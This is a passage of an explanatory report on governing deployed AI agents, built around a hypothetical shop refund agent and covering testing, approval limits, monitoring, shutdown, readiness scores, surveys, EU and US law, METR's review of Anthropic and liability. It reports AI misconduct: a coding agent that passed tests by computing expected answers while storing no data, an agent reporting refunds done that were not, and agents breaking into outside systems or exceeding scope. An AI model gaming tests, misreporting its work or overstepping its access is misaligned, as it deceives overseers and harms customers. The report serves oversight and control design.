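Before customers use the agent, the shop tests it on its own set of cases. Huxiu's *Agent 评测，正在成为 AI 产品的新分水岭* (2026), an article for AI product builders, recommends starting with 50 to 200 good cases that cover the main work and the most serious risks. The shop's set might include a cracked kettle, an order from 40 days ago, and a customer who claims the manager has already approved the refund.

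The tests also have to check how the agent reached its result. A test that checks only the amount of a refund will pass an agent that gets the amount right but never confirms who the customer is. Huxiu advises teams to define the few things an agent must never do and otherwise let it choose its own steps. Most of the work is in deciding what counts as correct. Someone who understands returns has to write down the right answer for each case, including cases on which employees disagree.

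An agent can pass every test and still fail at its job. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but no longer stored any data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the new program calculated the expected answers instead.

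This was possible because nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever users put into it, and because the test data were more predictable than real data. The shop could make the same mistakes if it checked that the agent closes cases but not that customers receive their money, and if it tested the agent only on clearly written complaints.

### Approval thresholds, logs and monitoring

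The shop may let the agent settle small refunds alone but require an employee's approval for those above €100. The payment system, not the agent, should enforce that limit. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's agents are ready for use, describes a finance agent asked to pay a supplier $75,000 when company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but no money moves until an authorised person approves it. The system records who asked, which version of the policy applied and why the payment stopped. To test the control, someone repeats the request with the approval added and checks that the payment goes through.

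A threshold for single payments is not enough, because an agent could pay out €5,000 as 51 refunds of under €100 each. The shop also needs limits per customer and per day. Each approval takes an employee's time and makes the customer wait.

The log should show which order and policy text the agent read, every tool call it made, what came back, and who approved the result. After a wrong refund, the shop can use the log to work out what went wrong and find other customers who received the same wrong answer, though the log can't prevent the error. The log also collects names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to limit who can read it and how long the records are kept.

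Monitoring has to compare what the agent reports with what happened. A later Huxiu article (August 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports that it has completed a refund when it has only looked something up. Every system responds normally, so an engineer watching for technical faults would see nothing wrong. The shop can easily catch this by matching each refund the agent reports against the payment system's records. Wrongly refused refunds leave no payment to match, so people still have to check a sample of cases for those.

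### Stopping the agent, undoing its work and changing its model

If a shop's AI support agent starts refunding the wrong people, someone has to be able to stop it at once. Suspending its account is the surest way, because that works whatever the model writes next. Complaints will keep arriving while the agent is suspended, and they will pile up if the shop has let most of its support staff go. A shop that wants to be able to stop its agent therefore also needs to keep people who can do the work.

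Undoing a refund means asking a customer to return money, which is slow and may fail. The shop could instead hold each refund for an hour before paying it. Employees would then have time to cancel a bad batch, but every honest customer would wait longer.

Many companies can't stop an agent from overspending. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 enterprises by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet. Only about 55% named a method that could cut off spending as it happened, with 30% using limits built into their platform and 25% having built software to intercept runaway agents. Another quarter sent work to cheaper models, which lowers the bill but doesn't stop an agent, and 21% relied on reading logs afterwards. Spending limits also don't stop an agent that causes damage without spending much.

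Replacing a model can make earlier test results invalid. In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the software around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of those needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. For 45% of them, performance fell and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers fit their software to one model and the next may act differently.

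Huxiu suggests limiting retesting by running the most critical cases after every change, the whole set at regular intervals, and a full test before adopting a new model. When an organisation retires an agent, it should close the agent's account and cancel its access keys, because a forgotten key works for anyone who finds it, including another agent.

### Why human approval weakens as volume grows

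The number of reviewers a company needs grows in proportion to the number of decisions they check. If $N$ is the number of cases a day, $a$ the share that needs approval, $m$ the minutes each review takes and $h$ the hours a day that each person spends reviewing, the number of reviewers is:

$$R = \frac{N \times a \times m}{60 \times h}$$

Suppose the shop receives 20,000 complaints a day, a careful review takes two minutes, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews. Checking every case would take about 667 hours a day and require about 111 reviewers. With that many reviewers, the agent would save little labour. If the shop employs only ten reviewers and still requires approval for everything, they can spend only about 11 seconds on each case.

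The table compares three ways to organise the work, assuming that the agent decides 2% of cases wrongly (400 a day), that a careful reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes and a hurried one 30%, and that the riskiest 1,800 cases contain half the mistakes.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Time per case | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every case carefully | 111 | 2 minutes | 360 | 40 |
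| Glance at every case | 10 | 11 seconds | 120 | 280 |
| Check only the riskiest 1,800 | 10 | 2 minutes | 180 | 220 |

With ten reviewers, the shop does better to leave 91% of cases unreviewed, as long as the cases it does review contain more than a third of the mistakes. Choosing those cases is difficult. The Princeton study found that an agent's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes, so the shop would have to select by amount, type of complaint or past errors.

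Reviewers can become less careful as an agent becomes more accurate. Someone who carefully checks 180 randomly chosen cases a day will see three or four mistakes a day if the agent's error rate is 2%, but only one every five or six days if it is 0.1%. After hundreds of correct decisions in a row, most people will probably read less closely. Reviewers may also see only the agent's summary of a case. If a customer requests a refund for a kettle and the summary leaves out a photograph showing that the kettle was already old, even a careful reviewer may approve the refund.

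Evidence from software suggests that this happens in practice. Claude Code users approved nearly all of its permission requests, and Anthropic suspected that many had stopped reading them. As the number of pull requests tripled at the company that set out to double its output, people reviewed a smaller share of them. A former telecommunications executive told Deloitte that their company had expected agents to automate jobs, but that monitoring the agents would at first mean more work for staff.

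Approval also determines who is responsible for a decision. An employee with 11 seconds per case becomes responsible for refunds they were not given time to examine, and the shop will have a record of a person approving each one.

### How many organisations have these controls

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. This self-reported figure is probably too high for companies in general, because Deloitte drew its sample from organisations "on the leading edge of AI".

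Only 23% of companies in the same survey used agents at even a moderate level, so many of those without a mature model had little to govern. The 21% therefore doesn't show that four companies in five had agents running without proper control. The lack of mature models is more worrying for the future, since 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years. Deloitte didn't report how many of the companies that already relied on agents lacked controls, which would have measured the gap directly.

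Other surveys asked different questions. A survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that most organisations still limit what agents can do alone (reported in Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). SAP's survey, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics, had much bleaker results.

| Source | Date | Who answered | What it measured | Result | Publisher's business |
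|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | A mature model for governing agents | 21% | Sells advice on agents |
| Wilson | Published September 2026 | 2,600 leaders in 13 countries | Fully prepared to deploy and scale agents | 3% | SAP sells agent software |
| Wilson | Published September 2026 | 200 Canadian leaders | No process for human review | 46% | SAP sells agent software |
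| Salivio | Published June 2026 | 1,100 technology workers | Organisation limits agents' autonomy | Most | Stack Overflow runs a site for programmers |
| Plumb | Published August 2026 | 107 enterprises | No way to stop an agent's spending in real time | 21% | VentureBeat publishes news and runs industry events |

Much of the difference between 21% and 3% probably comes from the wording, since few leaders would call their company "fully" prepared. The 46% without human review is harder to dismiss, but it matters more for some agents than others. A refund agent needs a formal review process, but an agent that summarises documents for staff may not, because the reader can check the summary against the original.

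Deloitte and SAP sell both agents and governance, so they have a commercial interest in reporting that agents are spreading faster than controls. That is no reason to think they invented the results, but neither tested whether any company's controls worked.

### The fall from 75% to 56%

In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let automated checks replace human approval for some of their agents' changes, or were building systems to allow this within a year. The July figure was 75%, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

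The August figure of 56% combines 32% who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with 24% who were still working towards it. The survey had 140 respondents, but 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of about 118 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. If July's sample was similar in size, the 19-point fall is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

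But the two samples were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the fall could reflect who answered. Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, but that can't explain the fall, because they were more willing than others to do without human review. If decision-makers and other respondents had kept their July views, the August mix would have raised the overall figure to about 77%. Among decision-makers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

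Other differences between the samples may still matter. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is unlikely within one stable group of companies. In an earlier round, republished by Machine Learning Times, about two-thirds allowed such changes or were working towards them. If VentureBeat calculated all three figures in the same way, the share rose before it fell. The August result is decent evidence that many of these enterprises wanted to keep human approval, but not that enterprises in general were losing trust in agents.

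They had reason to be cautious. Of the August respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed a customer in the past year. This figure is a share of respondents, not of agents, so a company that released 50 features and had trouble with one would count the same as a company whose only agent failed.

### Scoring readiness with the ProofAgent Index

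With so many controls, a manager may want one number that shows whether an agent is ready. Bousetouane proposes the ProofAgent Index, which combines four scores from 0 to 100:

- Evaluation ($E$) covers how the agent behaves in tests, including attempts to manipulate it.
- Context ($Q$) covers the quality of its instructions, information and tool descriptions.
- Compliance ($C$) covers evidence that it meets the laws and policies that apply.
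- Governance ($G$) covers ownership, approval, monitoring and the means to reverse its actions.

With equal weights, the index is their geometric mean:

$$\text{index} = (E \times Q \times C \times G)^{1/4}$$

Suppose the refund agent scores 95 for evaluation, 90 for context and 85 for compliance, but only 20 for governance because the shop has no monitoring and no way to reverse a bad batch of refunds. The ordinary average is 72.5, but the geometric mean is about 62 because a single low score reduces it more. In Bousetouane's tests, an agent needed 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready", so this agent would be "ready with caveats" by the ordinary average but not by the geometric mean.

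The agent narrowly fails. If the shop raised its governance score from 20 to 25, the index would rise to 65.3 and the agent would pass. The index therefore also has blocking rules. Some faults, such as a critical safety failure, missing mandatory compliance evidence or an unresolved governance problem, cap the score at 64 however high the other scores are. These rules protect against a serious weakness more reliably than the geometric mean does, but someone still has to decide which faults should block a release.

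Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations, combining three models, two industries and two operating setups, one weak and one strong. Each configuration's index came from one set of test conversations, and its pass or fail result came from another. Four configurations passed and eight failed, which gives 32 pairs of a pass and a failure. The index ranked the passing configuration higher in 31 pairs and tied in one, for a score of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

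Bousetouane reports that simpler methods scored lower, with 0.94 for the ordinary average and 0.80 for the evaluation score alone. Those figures don't match the published table of results. In the table, every configuration that passed had an evaluation score of at least 96, and every one that failed scored about 52 or less, so the evaluation score alone separated them perfectly. The ordinary average misordered only one pair, which gives 0.97. On these data, the other three dimensions added nothing to the prediction. The blocking rules made no difference either, because every blocked configuration already scored below 57.

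This doesn't prove that governance is unimportant. The final exam consisted of test conversations, so it's unsurprising that behaviour in earlier conversations predicted the result. Such an exam can't show what happens when an agent's owner leaves the company or a customer appeals. The study also doesn't show that the index predicts failures in real use, and Bousetouane's employer, which develops the software that calculates the index, would benefit if companies believed it does. Huxiu rejects combined scores altogether, arguing that a release decision depends on the risk in particular situations. Bousetouane partly agrees, and considers the breakdown of the score as useful as the total.

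### The readiness levels of CAGE-1

CAGE-1 rates an agent on twelve dimensions, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something fails. Ratings run from 0, meaning no control, to 4, meaning software enforces the control and keeps evidence that someone can replay. Before production, an agent should reach at least 3 in every dimension that carries high risk for its job. Level 3 requires software to enforce the control while the agent runs, so a written policy alone isn't enough. The ratings aren't averaged, so good test results can't make up for weak governance.

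CAGE-1 also has five levels of deployment. For the refund agent, they would look like this.

| Level | Name | What the refund agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Experimental | Handle invented complaints in a sandbox |
| 1 | Assisted | Find orders and summarise the policy for an employee |
| 2 | Supervised | Prepare refunds that an employee must approve |
| 3 | Controlled | Pay refunds under €100 within enforced limits |
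| 4 | Assured | Run the approved refund process, with constant monitoring, replayable records and regular reviews |

These levels resemble the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues define by the user's role, but CAGE-1 requires more evidence as the agent gains freedom. So the shop can't move its agent from level 2 to level 4 just by removing the employee who approves refunds. CAGE-1 suits the question of readiness better than the ProofAgent Index because it determines how much the agent may do rather than whether it may run. A shop with a capable agent but poor records could keep it at level 2. Sure recommends that most companies begin at level 1 or 2.

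CAGE-1 has even less evidence behind it than the index. Its cases are invented, and Sure assigned the scores that show agents improving once the controls are in place. Nobody has shown that two assessors would give the same agent the same twelve ratings, or that agents with higher ratings cause less harm.

### Do organisations with more controls have fewer failures?

The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries about AI agents that deal with customers. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down such an agent after launch, and that the share was 81% among those with the most mature governance.

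The number of agents withdrawn can differ from the number that fail, because a company must notice a problem and be able to act on it before it withdraws an agent. Good governance makes both more likely. Suppose 90 of 100 companies with weak monitoring have an agent that leaks customer data, but only half of them notice, so they withdraw 45 agents. If 60 of 100 companies with strong monitoring have a leak and all of them notice, they withdraw 60. The better-governed companies would have a third fewer leaks but a third more withdrawals.

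Companies with more controls may also run more agents, or riskier ones, and some may have added controls only after a failure. *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, VentureBeat's summary of its July survey, reports a similarly odd result. Enterprises where a faulty agent had passed testing were the most likely to remove human review, but they may also have used agents most.

Bousetouane's experiment comes closer to measuring cause and effect, because it gave the same models different setups. With weak instructions, loosely described tools and few safeguards, the middle of the three models made a serious mistake in 49.8% of test exchanges. With better instructions, safeguards and governance evidence, the rate fell to 0.5%. The weakest model improved too, but still failed 52.1% of the time. The experiment changed all of these things at once, so the clearer instructions may account for most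 of the improvement. The exchanges were also designed to cause mistakes, and the models were well behind those of late 2026.

There is less evidence on whether controls help companies deploy more. Deloitte reports that companies whose senior leaders are active in AI governance get significantly more business value from AI than those that leave governance to technical teams. That could mean governance helps, or that leaders pay more attention to AI where it is already making money.

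A company with many agents could run its own test of whether a control works. It could introduce the control for half of the agents, chosen at random, and have people who don't know which half is which check a sample of decisions from both. None of these surveys did anything similar. Some controls hardly need such a trial, since anyone can check a refund limit by trying to exceed it. Evidence is most needed for controls that depend on people's attention, such as approvals and reviews, which are also the ones companies rely on most.

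## Laws, standards and outside checks

As of December 2026, AI laws require much more of the companies that develop the most capable models than of the organisations that use agents. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds must obey the same consumer and discrimination law as if an employee handled them. In Europe, data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect people, though a small refund probably doesn't meet that threshold. The European Union's AI Act will add stricter duties for some uses of agents from December 2027.

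### How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents and classifies an AI system mainly by its purpose. Its strictest rules, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety legislation already covers, such as a medical device. Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

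The refund agent would probably not be high-risk, because settling complaints about kettles isn't on the list. A system the shop built on the same model to rank job applicants would be. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, suppliers therefore have to state what their system is for, consistently in all their materials, and describe each potential use if there are several. This is harder for a general office agent than for ordinary software, because a customer can give the agent a new purpose by typing a new instruction. Under the Act, a customer who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the supplier's duties.

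Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person approves each decision or the work is split among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that human approval leaves the system's purpose, and so its classification, unchanged. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If one agent reads job applications, another scores them and another writes the shortlist, the draft treats them together as one high-risk system. The final guidelines could differ.

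The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. It took effect six days before that date. The new dates below come from the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Steptoe, another law firm, stresses that the postponement did not affect most other duties.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who must meet it | Applies from |
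|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | Suppliers and deployers | February 2025 |
| Document general-purpose models and, for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks | Model developers | August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Suppliers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as one that ranks job applicants | Suppliers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
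| High-risk duties for systems inside regulated products | Suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Once the high-risk duties start, a supplier will have to test its system for accuracy and robustness, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Several controls that careful companies already use will then be compulsory for an agent that ranks job applicants, though most of them will remain optional for the shop's refund agent.

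### The Commission's first cases

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which most agents run on. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amended Act (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026) covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, even one with no office there.

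The Commission's AI Office first used these powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The requests, which it disclosed in October, covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Office had found the documents the companies published voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

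Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg article whose unnamed sources said formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out from the start. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources said that they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

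The wording supports arguments on both sides, because neither company meant to test its agents in the real world, but the agents did reach real systems. One of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7, is a public product, and the exemption would be a weaker defence for Anthropic if the model was already on sale when Anthropic ran the test.

If the companies win, the Act will not cover the setting where the most serious agent failures of 2026 happened. If the Commission wins, developers will have a stronger legal reason to secure their tests, but perhaps also a reason to say less about them, since both investigations would concern incidents that the companies disclosed themselves.

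### State laws and federal bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law that regulates advanced AI models in general, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR's guide for staff at AI companies also covers Illinois's SB 315, which concerns the same group of developers.

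These measures target disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The damage from an agent erasing a small company's customer data would fall far below that threshold, and SB 53 imposes no duties on a business merely because it uses a developer's model.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

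- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing agents because it covers unintended actions against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. But all three proposals focus on developers of frontier models. A company that gave an ordinary agent too much access to its own database would still be accountable mainly to its customers and under existing law.

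### Voluntary frameworks and certificates

Voluntary frameworks offer more specific advice to organisations that deploy agents. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund agent, the shop would name the people responsible, work out whom a wrong decision could harm, test how often the agent makes wrong decisions, and then reduce or accept the risk. The framework covers AI in general and sets no pass mark.

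Singapore's government published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The government advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, for instance by restricting its tools and data, and to make particular people accountable for the agent. It also advises them to use technical controls throughout the agent's life and to give users enough information and training to meet their own responsibilities. This is close to what the shop needs, but the framework is voluntary.

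A company that wants a credential to show customers can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate covers only this management process, so it doesn't show that any particular agent works.

The auditor visiting the shop might ask for the refund agent's latest risk assessment, the name of the agent's owner, and proof that someone acted on the last complaint. Even if the agent got one refund in ten wrong, the shop could pass as long as it had recorded the problem and was dealing with it in an orderly way. To find the error rate, someone would have to give the agent several hundred complaints and check its decisions. But that test would miss some things the auditor looks for, such as whether anyone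 will repeat it when the shop changes the model.

A certificate is therefore useful evidence about governance but weak evidence about reliability. Buyers who want assurance about an agent should ask for both the certificate and the test results for the version on sale.

### Testing a particular agent

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing agents and named three risks: outside attacks, planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. In February 2026 it also launched an initiative to develop standards for agents.

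Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the reliability study, focuses on models that nobody has tampered with. They argue that if an airline's agent approves the same refund request three times out of five, it is enforcing policy inconsistently, which is a security problem even without an attacker. They recommend assessing agents with the same kinds of test as that study, including repeated runs and reworded requests.

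They also want organisations to set minimum scores before an agent leaves the sandbox, with higher minimums for agents that handle money, and to retest agents regularly. They suggest that NIST standardise the method so that buyers can compare agents.

The Princeton researchers say NIST's existing frameworks cover deliberate attacks but don't fully cover unreliable behaviour. This criticism is a little harsh on the AI Risk Management Framework, which lists reliability among the qualities of trustworthy AI. But it doesn't specify how many times to run a test or what score is good enough, and a company can follow it without measuring consistency.

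Buyers usually can't look up such results either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private, so the figures measure disclosure. But an unpublished test gives buyers no assurance. The index also covers agents well known enough that outsiders had reason to look.

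### What METR could see at Anthropic

A company that won't publish its evidence can still let an outsider inspect it privately. METR carried out such an inspection at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It didn't test an agent on sale, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code is ready for a given job. But it does show how much outside checking an AI company currently allows on a sensitive subject, and what limits it sets.

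Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR describes its access to internal data as "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, but it couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

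Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that it had made redactions for Anthropic, and it listed the kinds of evidence removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down.

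Readers can therefore examine some of METR's conclusions much more closely than others. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also published the estimates that other methods give. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers can see from these figures that the acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain.

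METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much harder to check. Its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent a further speed-up over the next year is also much harder to check, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Even the index depends partly on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from one jump.

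METR's independence also has limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR does depend on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether they give it access again. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had no legal right to insist on that check, whereas a financial auditor usually has a legal right to see a company's accounts.

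METR's judgement is still worth taking seriously because it has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

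The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of the company's view. The public would probably not have known about the difference if an outsider had not read both versions.

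Outside assessments don't always involve so much redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. The pace of a company's research is probably a more valuable secret than the behaviour of its agents. If so, assessors who test agents for safety may be able to publish more of their evidence than METR could at Anthropic.

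Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged, in an accord with the White House, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Others can't repeat the redacted part of METR's work at Anthropic.

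### Who is liable when an agent errs

The best-known decision on this question concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy, which another page of the website stated correctly, did not allow claims after travel.

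Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in February 2024. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason customers should have to check one page of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

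Princeton University researchers overstate the ruling when they cite it as having established that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. It was a small-claims ruling that binds no other court, and it concerned a system that only gave information. Even so, under the same reasoning, a shop whose refund agent promises a customer €80 would struggle to argue that the agent made the promise independently, especially if the agent also controls the payments.

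The ruling didn't settle whether a company can recover its loss from the model's supplier. For most businesses, that will depend on the contract and on who caused the error. The supplier has a good defence if, for example, a shop gave the agent an outdated refund policy. If the policy was correct and the agent didn't follow it, the shop has a better claim, but it would need logs showing what the agent read and did.

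People injured by an AI agent may soon find it easier to claim compensation in the EU. New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund an agent wrongly refused would still have to rely on consumer and contract law.

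## Explanations for the gap and disputes about its meaning

People use the phrase "capability-governance gap" for two different problems. One is the hazard of an agent doing more than an organization's controls can support. For example, a shop might let its refund agent pay out money before anyone has tested the payment limit. The other is a delay in using a capable agent, which loses the organization the work the agent could have done. A shop's agent might settle complaints well in tests but stay switched off because nobody can agree who should approve large refunds.

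EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, reported in September that organisations were deploying AI and autonomous systems rapidly while their processes and controls failed to keep pace. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) argues that capable models fail to reach production because of obstacles inside organisations, including weak governance. EY sells assurance, and Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services firm that helps companies deploy AI, so both have an interest in the problems they describe.

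The hazard and the delay should produce different observations.

| What to look at | If agents are a hazard | If agents are delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | Many have more access than their owners can justify | Capable agents remain in pilots |
| Failures | Standard controls would have stopped many of them | There are few, because few agents are running |
| After a company adds controls | Failures fall, and use stays level or falls | Use rises |
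| After a better model arrives | Use rises, and so does the amount of unchecked work | Use hardly changes |

Most surveys can't show whether companies are running agents without proper approval or leaving them idle because they have no approval process. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. Managers in either situation could be among the 87%.

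More direct evidence of the hazard comes from a survey by the research firm EMA, in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino, 2026). The figure doesn't measure severity, because an enterprise with one harmless overstep counts the same as one with a deleted database. But agents must have been running at those enterprises to overstep. The database deletions of 2025 and 2026 are also consistent with the hazard, since ordinary controls would have prevented most of them.

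The evidence of delay is weaker, because a pilot can stall for many reasons. Costa describes six stages that a project must pass: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's systems, governance, redesigning the work, getting people to use it, and producing measurable value. If 60% of projects pass each stage, independently of the others, about 5% pass all six ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$). That matches the finding from MIT's NANDA project that about 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit.

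Costa presents the pass rates as illustrative. The match isn't evidence for these particular stages, because any three stages that each had a pass rate of 37% would give the same result. In the model, governance alone can explain little of the delay, because the share of projects that succeeded would rise only from about 5% to 8% if every project passed the governance stage.

A company can have both problems at once. Its engineers may be running coding agents that nobody has registered, while its lawyers delay a refund agent that would be safe with a €100 limit.

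### Is the hazard growing?

The usual argument that the hazard is growing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What agents can do is increasing quickly.
2. The means of governing them are improving more slowly.
3. Organisations deploy agents regardless.
4. Exposure to harm therefore accumulates.

The claim about capability is well supported for work that a program can check. METR's time horizons for such work were growing about tenfold a year by late 2026. Reliability has improved much less. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts the gain at five or ten percentage points over about two years. This strengthens the argument, because an agent that is more capable but almost as unreliable as before can do more damage when it goes wrong.

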